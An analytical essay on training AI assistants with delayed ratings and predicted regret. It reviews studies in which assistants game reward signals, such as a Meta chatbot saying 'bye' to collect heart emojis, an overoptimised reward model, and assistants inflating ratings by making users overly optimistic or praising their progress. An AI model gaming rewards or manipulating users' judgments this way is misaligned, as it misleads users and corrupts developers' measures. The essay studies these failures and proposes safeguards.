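A rating at the end of the conversation would have shown practically no difference between the assistants. Immediate ratings are partly predictions of the outcome, and Liang and colleagues point out that an assistant can raise its ratings by making people too optimistic. A simulation run separately from the conversation may get the outcome wrong, but the assistant can't bias it in its own favour.

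This is good evidence that knowing the outcome improves training when the outcome is as clear as a television's resolution. Nobody can simulate as confidently whether a person will be glad she left her job. The researchers also gave participants their requirements, and participants learned the result within minutes, so the study provides little evidence about how people's opinions change over a month.

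### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained an assistant using the heart emoji that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Hearts are in-the-moment ratings, but the team chose them partly because they were linked to later use. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

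Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The team trained a model to predict hearts from a million examples and added the model's score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The model gained some of them by saying goodbye. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version responded to gibberish by wishing the user a fantastic day and saying goodbye, then did the same on the next turn. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

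The predictor had looked excellent beforehand. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts, but nobody had trained those models to earn hearts. The predictor also correctly forecast that the new versions would get more hearts. But hearts became a worse sign of a good reply once the assistant was trained to earn them.

### One answer for 300 replies

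Delayed ratings are even harder to train on than hearts. Suppose someone has 40 conversations with an assistant in a month, receives 300 replies, and then, when asked, says she regrets some of that time. Her answer doesn't show which replies were responsible. Most people who are asked won't answer, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the others do.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being, and they describe three kinds of training signal for it. The one that requires the fewest resources scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. Telling her that the other person is probably busy comforts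 her each time, but weeks of such replies may delay an honest look at the situation. Researchers would still have to check whether replies with these features lead to better outcomes.

Comparing whole conversations by how they turned out provides the most expensive signal. The remaining option is to train a model on past outcomes to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part.

Such predictions can also be used to divide credit among replies. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that a user will be glad of the conversation in a month's time, and its estimate moves to 60%, 55% and 70% after the next three replies. Those replies get rewards of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.15, which add up to the overall rise of 0.20. Because only changes count, a poor reply gets no credit for appearing in a conversation that was already going well. *MICA* (2026) uses a similar reward to train emotional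 support assistants, though it tracks the feelings of simulated users.

Companies already make related predictions. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses people's behaviour to estimate how satisfied they are with Google's AI-written search summaries. It removes one behavioural signal at a time to see which most affect the estimate. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trains its feed on what an item leads users to do later and checks the results in split tests. But Pinterest's long-term target is still activity and return visits, so using a longer horizon doesn't by itself mean a company is optimizing for satisfaction rather than engagement.

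### Why the prediction gets worse

Like the Division model, any predictor of people's judgments can fail once a developer trains an AI to score highly on it, because training favours unfamiliar replies that the predictor overrates.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening to Meta while it was training chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. The team tested each new version on users for a week. In successful versions, the reward model scored the new chatbot's replies higher than the old one's 50% to 65% of the time. This win rate jumped to 70.7% for version 12, but the share of people using the chatbot barely changed and users' engagement with it fell by 2.9%. A second reward-model score, based on internal testers' conversations, had dropped to 43.7%. The team now treats a large gap between the two scores, or a win rate above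 65%, as a warning.

Version 12 failed differently from the chatbot that kept saying goodbye, which did collect more hearts. Version 12 didn't even produce the engagement it was meant to. A developer who trains on predicted regret has to watch for both problems, because the prediction may stop matching what users say, and their reports may stop reflecting how they are doing.

Predictors also go out of date. Meta's September 2024 reward model picked the reply that annotators preferred in 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch of data, but in only 57.2% from the next month's batch. When annotators were chatting with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Retraining on the new batch recovered most of the lost accuracy. But Meta released eight versions in about nine months, and a developer working at that pace who waited a month for each rating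 would get the ratings for one version just as the next replaced it.

### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer can use delayed ratings to train an assistant, to choose between finished versions, or only to check the version it has chosen. Each use makes the ratings less independent as evidence. OpenAI's split test of GPT-4o had this weakness because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which had already been used in training.

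Besides running launch tests of a week or two, social media platforms keep some users on the old version of a feature and compare them with everyone else after six to twelve months. An AI developer could do the same with a change in style, such as a warmer tone, but wouldn't want to deny people a more capable model for that long.

If a developer does train on predicted regret, it should keep the real answers of a fresh random sample of users out of the training data. If the developer uses these answers to choose the best version, they will tend to overstate how good that version is. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each one's score has a standard error of one point. The highest-scoring version will look about 1.9 points better than average by luck alone, so the developer needs new respondents to confirm the choice.

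Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-up questions for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them. This order is sensible because a flawed question can affect every reply if it is used in training, but in evaluation it misleads developers only when they base a decision on it.

### An eleven-week evaluation

A developer could start by testing one habit, such as ending every reply with a question. Users who agreed to take part would be randomly assigned a version with or without the habit for five weeks. The result might still apply to the next model, which makes a slow study more worthwhile.

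In the first and fifth weeks, some users would see two unlabelled answers to one of their own questions, one from each version, and try both before choosing. A larger group would report, the day after a conversation and again a month later, whether the assistant had left them more able to do the task themselves, if they wanted that, and whether they had spent longer than they meant to.

After the five weeks, a third group would set a target for their use and take a break of either two weeks or one day. A month later, the researchers would compare the group's use with the target.

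The group sizes below give an 80% chance of detecting the difference shown, at the usual 5% significance level. The costs are based on $20 for the comparisons, $10 for the questions, and the $102 and $28 that Zhao and colleagues paid for their breaks.

| Part | People who finish | Difference it could detect | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons after use | 600 | A fall from 60% to 52% | $12,000 |
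| Need and regret questions | 1,100 per version | 20% versus 25% with regrets | $22,000 |
| Two-week break | 330 per version | 25% versus 35% exceeding their own target | $67,300 |
| One-day break | 330 per version | Baseline for the longer break | $18,500 |

Payments come to about $120,000, before staff, recruitment and dropouts, which a large developer could afford. A study of 600 people could detect that a preference had shrunk to 52%, but it would take about 4,900 to distinguish 52% from an even split. The study would also miss effects that take two years to appear, like Facebook's.

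### Tools, paternalism and surveys

Measures designed to catch compulsive gaming may be less relevant to AI assistants, since most people use an assistant to get something done. Anderson and colleagues think immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding, summarising and search, and want their well-being mode for matters such as relationships and hard decisions. Practical answers can also cause problems that appear later, but a developer can find those by asking users afterwards whether the answer worked.

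The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, but later regret can come from guilt rather than better judgment. Sharma and colleagues allow that people who approve of disempowering conversations may have a robust desire to defer to the AI, and point out that deference isn't harmful in itself.

Relying on users' own later judgments is less paternalistic than using a developer's idea of a good life. But a reward model applies other people's judgments to each user. If 60% of people came to regret their late-night conversations, training on that regret could produce an assistant that also cuts conversations short for the 40% who didn't regret them.

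Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. It would briefly explain why when it disagreed, and users could overrule it. This respects users' choices, but few may make one. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. A well-being mode that users have to find could be used just as rarely. Making it the default would mean choosing on users' behalf, but developers also do that when they train the default on immediate approval.

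Surveys also intrude on users' privacy. A question about last month's conversation on a failing marriage reminds the user that the company still has a record of it. For an evaluation, the developer only needs to know which version she used, so it can store her answer separately from the transcript. To train on her answer, the developer has to link it to the transcript, which is another reason to begin with evaluation.

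Companies can also game their own surveys. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. They add that users rarely give less than four on a five-point scale, so a company can easily report high satisfaction. Publishing the questions before collecting the answers would make both tricks harder.

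If training rewards what people say a month later, an assistant may also learn to inflate those answers, for example by telling users every Friday how much progress they have made. Simulated hindsight guards against this because the assistant can't influence the simulation the way it can influence what real users remember. Where possible, a developer should also check results that don't depend on memory, such as whether a student can now solve the problem without help.
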